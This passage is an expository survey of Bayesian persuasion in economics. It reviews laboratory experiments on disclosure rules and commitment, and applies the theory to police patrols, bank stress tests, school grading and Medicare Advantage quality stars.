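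Firms can also time feedback to get more work out of employees. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2024), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, let the firm choose pay and feedback together. In the best scheme, the employee first works without feedback. The firm then becomes fully transparent, and she stops as soon as she has met the performance threshold. Hiding information leads to more effort, but it also makes her more expensive to motivate.

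Kamenica describes a related model by Ely and Szydlowski, in which an employee doesn't know how much work a promotion requires. Suppose the promotion is worth 1 to her, each month of work costs her 0.2, and the job takes either three months or seven, with equal probability. If the firm tells her which at the start, she does the three-month job but refuses the seven-month one, so she works 1.5 months on average. If it never tells her, she doesn't start. If it commits to telling her after three months whether she has finished, she is just willing to begin. If she then learns that she has four months left, she continues, because the promotion is worth more than the 0.8 those months will cost her. She now works five months on average, and half the time she does a seven-month job that she would have refused at the start if she had known its length.

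## What people do in laboratory tests

The theory requires the sender to recognize that he can gain by committing to a disclosure rule, and to find the rule that leaves the receiver just willing to do what he wants. The receiver must update her beliefs correctly and do what the sender wants even when she is exactly indifferent. Since 2017, several groups of experimenters have tested whether people behave this way, mostly with students playing for small sums of money.

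### Five cards and five envelopes

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, turned the courtroom problem into a card game. The sender has two red cards and three blue ones, and puts each card into a red or blue envelope. The receiver sees how he filled the envelopes. A computer picks an envelope at random, and she guesses the colour of the card inside. She earns a point for a correct guess, and he earns a point whenever she guesses red. Filling the envelopes amounts to choosing a disclosure rule, but neither player has to think about conditional probabilities.

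Suppose the sender puts both red cards and two of the three blue ones into red envelopes. A red envelope then holds a red card half the time, and four envelopes in five are red, so he wins 80 percent of rounds if the receiver always guesses red at even odds. If he puts only one blue card in with the reds, a red envelope holds a red card two times in three, and he wins 60 percent of rounds if she always guesses red at those odds. The second arrangement is then better for him if she guesses red less than three-quarters of the time at even odds. According to *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”* (Lu, 2017), receivers at even odds guessed red only about 60 percent of the time, which cuts the sender's wins under the first arrangement to 48 percent of rounds.

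Receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds. In a pilot with 16 paid rounds, senders could fill the envelopes however they liked, and Nguyen found their choices consistent with picking at random. She then limited them to four arrangements, raised the number of paid rounds to 80 and showed each sender what every arrangement had earned on average so far. The share of senders who chose the best arrangement rose from about a third to about 70 percent. By Lu's count, half of the senders settled on the best arrangement, a quarter settled on another one and a quarter never settled. Nguyen changed three things at once, so we can't tell from her results whether practice, feedback or the limit on arrangements made the difference.

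### An urn, two sliders and a chance to cheat

Senders in Nguyen's experiment could not depart from the rule they had announced, whereas Fréchette and colleagues varied how firmly the rule bound the sender, in an experiment with 384 undergraduates at New York University. The computer drew one ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 if she guessed its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. The prior probability of red was one third, and a receiver who wanted to be right should have guessed red when her posterior probability of red was at least one half.

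Each round has up to three stages:

1. The sender sets a disclosure rule with two sliders, one for each colour of ball. The sliders fix the probabilities of sending "red", "blue" or a blank message.
2. The sender learns the colour of the ball and can secretly change what he does for that colour. With full commitment, this stage does not take place.
3. The receiver sees the rule from stage 1 but not the revision. She knows the probability that the message comes from the original rule, and she states a guess for each message she might get.

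That probability was 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message. In the other half messages were verifiable, so the software did not let him send "red" for a blue ball or "blue" for a red one, though he could always send a blank. Each student took part in only one of the six treatments and kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with a new random partner each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

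With full commitment and unrestricted messages, the sender faces the prosecutor's problem, and he should say "red" for the red ball and for half of the blue draws. If messages are verifiable, he can get the same result by sending the blank for every red ball and half of the blue draws. This strategy is counterintuitive because he must hide the news he would most like to prove. When commitment is weak, the theory predicts babbling with unrestricted messages and unravelling with verifiable ones.

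The experimenters measured information by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the receiver's guess. It is 0 if the guess has nothing to do with the ball, 1 if the guess is always right and 0.5 under the best rule with full commitment. To separate what senders revealed from receivers' mistakes, they calculated the correlation that a receiver who updates correctly would have achieved with the same messages:

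| Probability that the rule binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unrestricted messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment raised the amount of information when messages were unrestricted and lowered it when they were verifiable, but both effects were smaller than expected. As commitment rose from 20 percent to 100 percent, the correlation changed by 68 percent of the predicted amount with unrestricted messages and by only 26 percent with verifiable ones.

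In the treatments where the rule was binding 80 percent of the time, the experimenters could also compare the same sender's choices before and after he saw the ball. With unrestricted messages, the average correlation fell from 0.43 under the announced rules to 0.02 under the secret revisions. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. In both cases, senders departed from their announced rules in the direction that benefited them. A general liking for honesty could explain the increase with verifiable messages, but it could not also explain the drop with unrestricted ones.

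Receivers also took commitment into account, evidently discounting an announced rule that would probably not be carried out. With unrestricted messages and full commitment, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the rule implied a posterior probability of red above one half than when it implied one below. When the rule bound only 20 percent of the time, the difference was 6 points. With verifiable messages, the differences were 56 and 14 points.

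### Commitment blindness

One of the theory's predictions failed. Under full commitment, verifiability should make no difference, but the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unrestricted ones. Fréchette and colleagues call this the information gap.

Receivers' errors can explain only part of the gap. The correlations in the table already exclude receivers' mistakes, but senders might still have been adapting to receivers who update badly. The experimenters therefore estimated how receivers actually responded and worked out the sender's best rule against those responses. If every sender had used that rule, the correlations would have been 0.75 and 0.60, a gap about a third as large as the one observed.

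The rest seems to come from senders. A clustering algorithm sorted their strategies in the 80 percent treatments into four typical patterns for each kind of message. The number in brackets is the correlation each pattern produces.

| Sender's pattern | Unrestricted messages | Verifiable messages |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the predicted strategy | 46% (0.51) | 23% (0.57) |
| Acts as if there were no commitment | 30% (0.01) | 33% (0.94) |
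| Responds to commitment but hides too little | – | 22% (0.89) |
| Leans towards telling the truth | 9% (0.64) | 22% (0.93) |
| No clear pattern | 15% (0.20) | – |

Fréchette and colleagues call the senders in the second row *commitment blind*. They choose their announced rule as if they were already looking at the ball and could say what they liked. With unrestricted messages, such a sender announces that he will say "red" whatever the colour. The receiver learns nothing from this, so the sender should earn nothing. With verifiable messages, he announces that he will prove red when the ball is red and send a blank otherwise, so the receiver learns the colour every time. The same mistake lowers the amount of information when messages are unrestricted and raises it when they are verifiable, which fits the gap. Lying aversion doesn't, since people who hate to lie would reveal more in both cases.

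The term "blindness" doesn't explain why these senders behave as they do. They may not understand what it means for a rule to bind them, or they may understand it but misjudge how receivers will react. They may also simply copy into the first stage what they plan to do in the second. Commenting on Nguyen's experiment, Lu had suggested checking whether senders behave the same way when a computer plays the receiver, which would help to separate misunderstanding from wrong beliefs about other people. Fréchette and colleagues kept human receivers, so their design can't show which explanation is right. They argued that senders' beliefs about receivers are central to communication and that a computer's behaviour would itself need explaining to the subjects.

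They also fitted a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always, and allow for one another's errors. It reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap at full commitment, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.41. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model takes the typical sender strategies in each treatment from the data, so it doesn't predict that some senders will be commitment blind. Once we allow for the strategies people used, ordinary noise accounts for most of the rest.

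Senders with unrestricted messages revealed too little by the correlation measure, but that measure does not reflect smaller changes in belief. If a message raises the belief in red from one third to 0.49, a receiver who updates correctly still guesses blue. A smoother measure is the difference between the average posterior when the ball is red and when it is blue. With unrestricted messages and full commitment, these averages were 0.53 and 0.23, and the difference of 0.30 is slightly more than the predicted 0.25. Many senders, then, revealed something but not enough to change a careful receiver's guess. Senders still revealed more with verifiable messages, where the difference was 0.69.

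In theory, a rule against misreporting adds nothing if the sender is fully committed. In an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, it more than doubled the correlation. They suggest it may be worth making false statements harder even where a sender's commitment is solid.

### Where receivers draw the line

*Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a simplified treatment with 70 more students, full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the correct posterior was above one half, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They responded to evidence, but less than the theory predicts, since a receiver who followed it would have guessed red 100 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second.

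The colour of the message also affected receivers' guesses, although in theory only the posterior should matter. When the posterior probability of red was at least one half, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time after the message "red" and 38 percent of the time after "blue". Some receivers sometimes guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive.

Individual behaviour is more orderly than these averages suggest. For each receiver, the experimenters looked for the posterior threshold that best fit her guesses, with red above it and blue below. They found that 46 percent of receivers never departed from a single threshold, and 89 percent kept to one in more than four guesses out of five. The thresholds varied a great deal. About a quarter of receivers were within 5 percentage points of a correct updater's threshold, and a third were within 10. Of the others, some wanted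 much stronger evidence than they needed and some were too easily convinced. Red guesses rise smoothly with the posterior partly because receivers switch at different points.

### Leaving the receiver a margin

The textbook rule leaves the receiver's belief at exactly one half, where the theory assumes that she guesses the way the sender wants. The 2019 working paper by Fréchette and colleagues reviews the first two experiments and reports that receivers at even odds did so only around 50 percent of the time. That rate is low enough to eliminate the sender's gain from the rule.

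To see why, take the prosecutor, whose prior is 0.3. If he aims for a posterior of h after "guilty", that message appears with probability 0.3/h. Let c(h) be the share of judges who convict at that posterior. His conviction rate is then

0.3 × c(h)/h.

If only half of the judges convict when they believe the probability of guilt is 0.5, the prosecutor wins 30 percent of cases, the same as with full disclosure. To do better, he should choose the probability h that maximizes c(h)/h, where c(h) is the share of judges who convict at h. For example, if three-quarters of judges convict at 0.6, choosing h = 0.6 would win him 37.5 percent of cases.

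The data similarly suggest that the sender should withhold some information, but less than is optimal in theory. In the full-commitment treatment with unrestricted messages, Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the best rule against real receivers has a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under this rule, the sender reports a blue ball truthfully about 63 percent of the time instead of half the time, so the correct posterior after a "red" message is about 0.57. With verifiable messages, the corresponding posterior is about 0.71. In both treatments, a rule that hid some information earned more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than a rule that revealed nothing.

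When receivers have different thresholds, a somewhat wrong rule also reduces the sender's payoff less than it would against textbook receivers. That may be one reason some senders were slow to find the best rule.

Senders do adjust to a more demanding receiver, though not by enough. In another treatment, the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised the posterior she should require to guess red from one half to three quarters. Senders revealed more, but by the smoother measure the increase, from 0.30 to 0.42, was only about a third of the rise from 0.25 to 0.63 that Fréchette and colleagues predicted. Some senders used a rule that was about right for the original receiver but too weak to persuade this one. The sender's task was as complicated as before, so complexity alone can't explain the difference between the two treatments.

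### Easier tasks and harder ones

According to Fréchette and colleagues, Au and Li (2018) simplified the task by letting the sender choose the posteriors directly, so the receiver did not have to update. Au and Li kept subjects with the same partner for ten rounds, and the theory they tested allows people to return kindness or unkindness. Here too, senders revealed less than full information on average, and about half of the receivers chose the action the sender wanted at a posterior of one half. If people hesitate at even odds when the screen shows them the odds, poor arithmetic cannot be the whole reason. A receiver who expects the same money from either guess may well use her guess to express an opinion of the sender, and Lu mentions that some of Nguyen's receivers may have been punishing senders for uninformative choices.

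Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, compared information with money as ways of influencing someone. They simplified the task by building parts of the equilibrium into it. Senders did better by persuading than by paying, and receivers were more demanding when offered money. On average, the senders' strategies were close to the prediction.

Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) reports strong support for the basic model in a treatment with one sender. Senders chose noisy rules, and receivers followed their suggestions. In a second treatment, two competing senders revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together they revealed more than the single sender did, but less than the full disclosure that the theory predicts.

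In all of these designs the receiver sees the sender's rule. Receivers do worse in experiments where they have to infer the sender's conduct. In *Online Appendix for Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, Geng and Guan study a persuader who wants an offer accepted and chooses how accurate a test of it will be. The receiver sees the accuracy and the result, but she also has to work out what the choice of a weak test reveals. Across their settings, errors about the persuader's strategy distorted beliefs more than errors in handling probabilities did for between 64 and 86 percent of receivers. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a similar result when a researcher can use private information to choose a sample that will win an evaluator's approval. Researchers behaved as predicted, but evaluators departed significantly from the prediction.

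These results suggest that commitment has a benefit the theory leaves out. A publicly known rule spares the receiver the part of the reasoning that people seem to do worst. This evidence is tentative because it compares experiments with different tasks.

Experiments without commitment also depart from theory in both directions. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that when facts were verifiable, senders in earlier experiments often withheld bad news and receivers were too optimistic about whatever was missing, so information did not unravel as theory predicts. When messages are unrestricted, people tend to tell more of the truth than theory predicts. In the urn experiment, when the rule bound only 20 percent of the time, the average correct posterior was still 0.41 for a red ball and 0.30 for a blue one, where theory predicts no difference. One possible reason comes from *Truth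 Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), in which senders recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected the true ones to be more believable. Even when lying paid, most senders whose task was to persuade chose to tell the truth.

### What a student laboratory cannot show

The subjects in the experiments by Nguyen and by Fréchette and colleagues were undergraduates. Their sessions were short, about 100 minutes in the urn experiment, and mistakes cost them little. In Nguyen's main sessions a point was worth 25 cents, so the better of the two arrangements described above earned a sender about three cents a round more than the textbook one. A law school that designs a grading scale, or a regulator that designs a test, has more at stake and can hire someone to do the calculation, but it usually chooses a rule once and keeps it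 for years, so it does not get 80 tries. It is not known whether such senders would be commitment blind. Nguyen's senders improved a great deal with practice and feedback, but a quarter of them still settled on the wrong arrangement.

More training might not help receivers either. Geng and Guan found no clear sign that students who had taken a game theory course were better at interpreting the persuader's strategy, although those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning did slightly better.

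In the laboratory, software enforces the disclosure rule and the instructions tell the receiver exactly how likely it is to bind, conditions that are hard to get elsewhere. These experiments can therefore show how people behave when commitment is real and everyone knows it, but not whether the public would believe a central bank or a prosecutor who claimed to be bound. The stakes are also lower when guessing the colour of a ball than when convicting someone. A judge at even odds may hesitate much more than a student does, so a prosecutor may need a wider margin than the one found in the laboratory.

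Finally, experimenters set their subjects' payoffs, so they know what the sender wants and can compute his best rule. Mensch points out that nearly all laboratory tests of persuasion have relied on this knowledge. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the sender's aims from the same behaviour they use to test the theory. Mensch addresses this problem with two conditions on the data that hold if and only if the observed behaviour would be optimal persuasion for a sender with some set of preferences.

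## Applying the framework to grades, patrols, stress tests and quality scores

In practice, a disclosure rule may be a patrol roster, a grading scheme or a formula for star ratings. Before we can use the theory to make recommendations, we have to identify which part of the institution corresponds to each part of the model.

| Disclosure rule | Sender | Receiver | State | What can hold the sender to the rule |
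|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol plan | Police | Drivers | Whether an officer is on this stretch of road today | A schedule fixed in advance and carried out |
| Stress test | Bank regulator | Investors | Whether a bank is sound | A test method published before the results |
| Grading scheme | School | Employers | A student's ability | A public grading policy, a curve or a fixed distribution |
| Quality score | Regulator | Buyers | A product's quality | A published formula |

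In the basic model, chance determines the state. But students decide how hard to study and insurers decide how much to spend on care, so a grading scheme or quality score can change the state as well as reveal it.

### Where to put the police

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the problem of deterring speeders to think about exams, and Kamenica shows how the speeding problem fits the persuasion model. Suppose the police can cover 20 percent of a road, and a driver decides on each mile whether to speed. The fine is twice what speeding is worth to her, so she obeys the limit wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least one half.

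The mile the driver is on serves as the message. She knows how often the police patrol that mile but not whether an officer is there today. However the police deploy their officers, the chance of meeting one must average 20 percent over the whole road, which is a form of the Bayes plausibility condition.

| Deployment | Chance of meeting an officer | Share of road with speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random each day | 20% everywhere | 100% |
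| The same known posts every day | 100% on a fifth of the road, 0% elsewhere | 80% |
| At random within a known 40% of the road | 50% on that 40%, 0% elsewhere | 60% |

This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 0.2. The police do best by producing posteriors of 0 and 0.5. They cannot reduce speeding below 60 percent of miles, because each mile on which drivers obey requires half an officer on average. If the fine were three times as high, drivers would obey whenever the chance of meeting an officer was at least one sixth. Random patrols would then stop speeding everywhere, and any hint about where the officers were could only help speeders.

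An exam works the same way. If it can cover a fifth of the syllabus, and pupils study a topic only when it is at least 50 percent likely to come up, the teacher should name 40 percent of the topics and set questions only on those. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find it hard to act, so a school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

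The police need commitment because they would like to announce patrols on every mile. Drivers who expected that would ignore the announcements.

### Announced radar controls in Belgium

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, assume that drivers gain different amounts from speeding, and plot the share who speed against the chance of a check. Because the police want this share to be low, they use the curve's convex envelope (the highest convex curve that never rises above it) instead of its concave envelope. The best plan divides drivers into at most two groups, one with a high chance of a check and the other with a low one, and the police must tell drivers which group they are in. If the original curve is convex, the police should treat everyone alike.

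In the worked example, drivers outside the patrolled zone were never checked. That is right when all drivers are the same, but Eeckhout and colleagues show that it is generally wasteful when some drivers respond even to a small risk, and they criticise Lazear's scheme for imposing a zero chance of a check there.

Their data come from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced through newspapers, radio and the internet which section of highway they would monitor and during which six-hour period, but not in which direction or for how long. They nearly always hid the radar. They fixed the schedule at least a month ahead, so they could not adapt it to the weather or traffic. According to an earlier draft, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), the police carried out every control they had planned.

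On the two main highways, a driver's estimated chance of being monitored was 20 to 24 percent during an announced control and 1 to 2 percent otherwise. Announcements reduced the number of speeders by 5.0 to 15.5 percent on one highway and by 8.0 to 18.7 percent on the other, depending on the statistical specification. Only 3 to 5 percent of vehicles were speeding to begin with, so the drop was at most about one vehicle in a hundred.

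The model also predicts that police with a larger budget should announce more controls without making each one more intense, because the two ends of the string in the drawing stay where they are. The limit on how many tickets the police could issue rose sharply in 2002. Announced controls rose from 1.2 percent of all possible combinations of place and time in 2000 to 6.2 percent in 2002, while the chance of being monitored during one stayed about the same.

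Eeckhout and colleagues also argue that the police were close to the social optimum. They estimate that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders and cost $5,670, which would break even if saving a life were worth $6.8 million, a figure within the usual range. This conclusion depends on the model because the police used only two intensities, so the data give two points on the curve but not its shape between them. That shape determines whether crackdowns are a good idea.

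### Checkpoints that drivers had to discover

The patrol model assumes that drivers know the plan. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied what happens while drivers are still learning it. The researchers randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to hold evening checkpoints for drunk drivers at the single best location, to rotate them among the three best locations, or to hold none. The experiment covered 40 stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011.

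Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The police caught fewer and fewer drunk drivers at the fixed locations but a steady number at the rotating ones, as one would expect if drivers learned which road to avoid. Drivers on the Belgian highways had little reason to change routes, because the alternatives were slow country roads.

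The result fits one comparison in the patrol table, where fixed posts leave more speeding than random patrols within a known part of the road. But the trial did not test the best rule, because it did not compare announced plans with unannounced ones, or a narrow patrolled zone with a wide one.

Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best campaign would last 100 days, to convince them that the police were checking every road. Had drivers known the police strategy from the beginning, the best campaign would last 20 days and put 90 percent of the checkpoints on the road drunk drivers prefer.

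### Which banks should pass a stress test

Kamenica observes that a planner might make everyone better off by releasing only partial information about banks' solvency, and he cites Goldstein and Leitner (2018) among the papers on stress tests. In their model, disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risks, but some disclosure may be necessary for any risk sharing to take place.

A simple example shows when partial disclosure is best. Suppose a bank collapses unless it can raise 1 by selling its assets, which are worth 1.2 if the bank is sound and 0.6 if it is weak. Investors pay what they expect the assets to be worth. The regulator wants as many banks as possible to survive.

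| Banks that survive, out of 100 | Bad times: 60 sound, 40 weak | Good times: 80 sound, 20 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator says nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Regulator reveals every result | 60 | 80 |
| Regulator uses the best rule | 90 | 100 |

In good times the average bank's assets are worth 1.08, so every bank survives if the regulator discloses nothing, while full disclosure would make the weak ones fail. In bad times the average is 0.96, and no bank survives if the regulator discloses nothing. The regulator should then pass all the sound banks and 30 of the weak ones, so that the banks that pass have assets worth exactly 1 on average.

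Sound banks sell for 1 under this rule instead of 1.2, so a bank that knows it is sound would prefer full disclosure. Before the test, when no bank knows how it will do, every bank prefers the rule that saves 90.

A regulator who could not commit would pass every bank in bad times, and investors would then buy from none of them. But partial commitment can be enough. The best rule passes three weak banks in four. By the reasoning in the section on credibility, the regulator can still achieve it if political pressure turns a weak bank's result into a pass as often as three times in four, provided that investors know the odds and the regulator reports truthfully the rest of the time.

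The US Federal Reserve publishes the hypothetical recession before each annual stress test and each large bank's projected capital ratios afterwards. Announcing the recession in advance limits the Fed's freedom to adjust the test to get the results it wants. Publishing each bank's ratios, however, is much closer to full disclosure than to the pooling in the example.

One argument for that much detail is that the example takes the number of weak banks as given. If weak banks pass three times in four, their managers have less reason to strengthen them.

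### Coarse grades and hard work

A school can also choose how much its grades reveal. Suppose it has equal numbers of students with abilities 1, 2 and 3, and that employers offer jobs worth 0, 6 and 8 to students they expect to have those abilities. With exact grades, the average job is worth 4.67. If the school issues no grades, employers expect an ability of 2 from everyone, and every student gets a job worth 6. The weakest students gain 6 and the strongest lose 2.

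The advantage depends on how employers reward ability. If the three jobs were worth 0, 2 and 8, exact grades would give an average of 3.33 and no grades would give 2. A school that cares about average placement should blur distinctions in the range where each increase in ability adds less to a job's value than the one before, and keep them where each increase adds more.

Both calculations hold employers' offers fixed. If good jobs are limited, students who benefit from their school's coarse grades take those jobs from students elsewhere, and the value of a grade changes when other schools change their grading. Kamenica cites Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010) and Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015) as extending the basic model to include such complications.

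The school may already know its students' abilities when it chooses its grading policy. Kamenica points out that this doesn't matter if there are many students, so that everyone knows the distribution of abilities in advance. But employers must know how the school turns ability into grades. A mandated grade distribution can hold the school to its policy if the school does not gain by swapping students between grades.

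The best disclosure rule can change when it also affects effort. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, Boleslavsky and Kim (2018) adapt the courtroom example by replacing the defendant with a student. A student who works becomes skilled with probability 0.3, and one who shirks never does. Working lowers the student's payoff by 0.2, and getting a job raises it by 1. Employers can't see who worked, and they hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be skilled.

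If the school ignored effort, it would give the good grade to every skilled student and three in seven unskilled ones. A student who worked would then get a job 60 percent of the time, for a payoff of 0.4 net of effort. A student who shirked would get the good grade with probability 3/7, for a payoff of 0.43. Everyone would therefore shirk, and employers, knowing this, would hire nobody.

Let y be the probability that an unskilled student gets the good grade. Students work if

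0.3 + 0.7y − 0.2 ≥ y,

which requires y to be at most 1/3. The school should choose exactly 1/3, and it then places 53 percent of its students. The same condition with other costs of working gives:

| Cost of working | Unskilled students who get the good grade | Students placed | Employers' belief after the good grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 or less | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 53% | 56% |
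| 0.25 | 17% | 42% | 72% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Above 0.30 | No scheme makes students work | 0% | – |

The harder it is to get students to work, the more informative the grades must be. This benefits employers, who gain nothing from the grades when the cost of effort is low but strictly gain when it is 0.2. More generally, Boleslavsky and Kim show that a school in this position should always reveal some information, because students have no reason to work without grades. They also show that the best rule may need one more message than there are states.

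Employers in the example would do worse if they could observe effort. They would refuse anyone they saw shirking, so students would work under any grading scheme, and the school could go back to giving the good grade to three in seven unskilled students. Boleslavsky and Kim also find a case in which letting the receiver observe effort reduces both effort and the information in the grades.

All of these figures follow from assumed costs and payoffs. They show that a school can inflate its grades too much if it ignores effort. How many real schools do so depends on their students' cost of studying, which has not been measured in these examples.

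### Stars for health insurance

Researchers have gone further in estimating a better disclosure rule from data for quality scores than for grades, patrols or stress tests. In the United States, retirees can choose a private health plan through Medicare Advantage instead of the public Medicare insurance. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), rates each plan from one to five stars based on measures of its quality in five areas, such as preventive care and access to care.

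If quality were fixed, an agency that wanted buyers to choose well would do best to publish everything it knew. But insurers choose their quality, and a firm with few competitors may invest too little in it even when buyers are fully informed. Suppose that a single firm sells to ten buyers and can choose one of three qualities:

| Quality | Total cost | Value to buyers | Firm's profit if buyers see the quality | Firm's profit if buyers see only a certificate for high quality | Buyers' value minus cost |
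|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 10 | 20 each | 190 | −10 | 190 |
| High | 70 | 25 each for five, 30 each for five | 180 | 180 | 205 |

High quality is best for society. But the firm charges everyone the same price and wants to sell to all ten buyers, so it can charge only 25 and gains nothing from the extra value to keener buyers. If buyers can see the quality, the firm chooses standard. If only high quality is certified, buyers assume that an uncertified product is minimal, because a firm has no reason to invest in quality that buyers can't see. The firm then makes 180 from high quality and nothing from the alternatives, so it chooses high quality.

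The certificate tells buyers less than full disclosure would, yet in equilibrium they know exactly what they are getting.

Vatter (2025), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, estimates how much a better scoring rule could achieve in Medicare Advantage. The study uses the yearly changes CMS makes to its star formula. When the same measurements earn a different number of stars, changes in enrolment show how much buyers value the quality behind each star, and changes in quality show what it costs insurers to improve. Vatter puts these estimates into a model in which insurers choose quality and prices and buyers choose plans, then searches for the formula that gives the highest total welfare.

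An earlier draft, Vatter (2022), also titled *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, has somewhat different totals and a fuller breakdown. Two of its findings come fairly directly from the data. New enrollees are about 20 percent more likely to choose a five-star plan than an otherwise equivalent two-star plan, and when the formula changes, insurers quickly shift investment towards whatever the new one rewards.

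The gains from a new formula are inferred from the model. In the published version, the better rule raises total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums, and more than half of the gain comes from higher quality rather than better-informed choices. A pass-or-fail certificate would achieve 98 percent of the welfare under the better rule. In the draft, the best formula has five levels, compared with nine in the current half-star system. It gives all low- and medium-quality plans the bottom rating, so an insurer with a mediocre plan loses customers unless it improves.

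In *What's behind that five-star rating?* (2023), a summary for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Vatter reports that the new formula would give 62.6 percent of plans only one star if the plans stayed as they are. After insurers responded, that share would fall to 26.5 percent.

The number of stars matters less than how the formula weights the five areas of quality. In the draft, 22.4 percent of plans are misclassified, meaning that a plan with a lower score is better by the buyers' own standards. According to SIEPR, the main reason is that CMS puts a lot of weight on how well plans manage chronic conditions, while buyers care more about access to good hospitals.

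The draft also compares the new formula with full information. If quality could not change, full information would produce about 58 percent more welfare than the new scores. When insurers can respond, the new scores would produce 7 percent more than full information. This advantage comes from restraining firms with market power, and it disappears when a market has about five competing insurers.

Vatter considers why CMS has not adopted such a formula. If an agency were unsure what buyers value and wanted to do as well as possible in the worst case, it would choose something close to the present stars. The model has to estimate buyers' preferences, so a cautious agency may have reason to hesitate before rewriting the formula around those estimates.

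The government also pays bonuses to highly rated plans, which gives insurers a reason to seek stars that the persuasion model leaves out. *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a brief from the advocacy organisation Arnold Ventures, puts these payments at $3 billion in 2015 and more than $12 billion in 2025. It finds little evidence that the bonus programme has improved quality or helped people choose a plan. This is in tension with Vatter's finding that both buyers and insurers respond to the stars, but the two findings can both be true if insurers improve mainly what the formula counts and buyers want something else. Insurers might also respond less if a regulator copied the stars without the bonuses.

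Even a formula that binds the regulator can fail if firms control the measurements that go into it. SIEPR gives the example of Columbia University, which fell from second to eighteenth place in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, and then out of the ranking, after it misrepresented its quality. The falsification models suggest setting the passing mark above the true standard in such cases, but Vatter's certificate uses a threshold that firms have to meet honestly.
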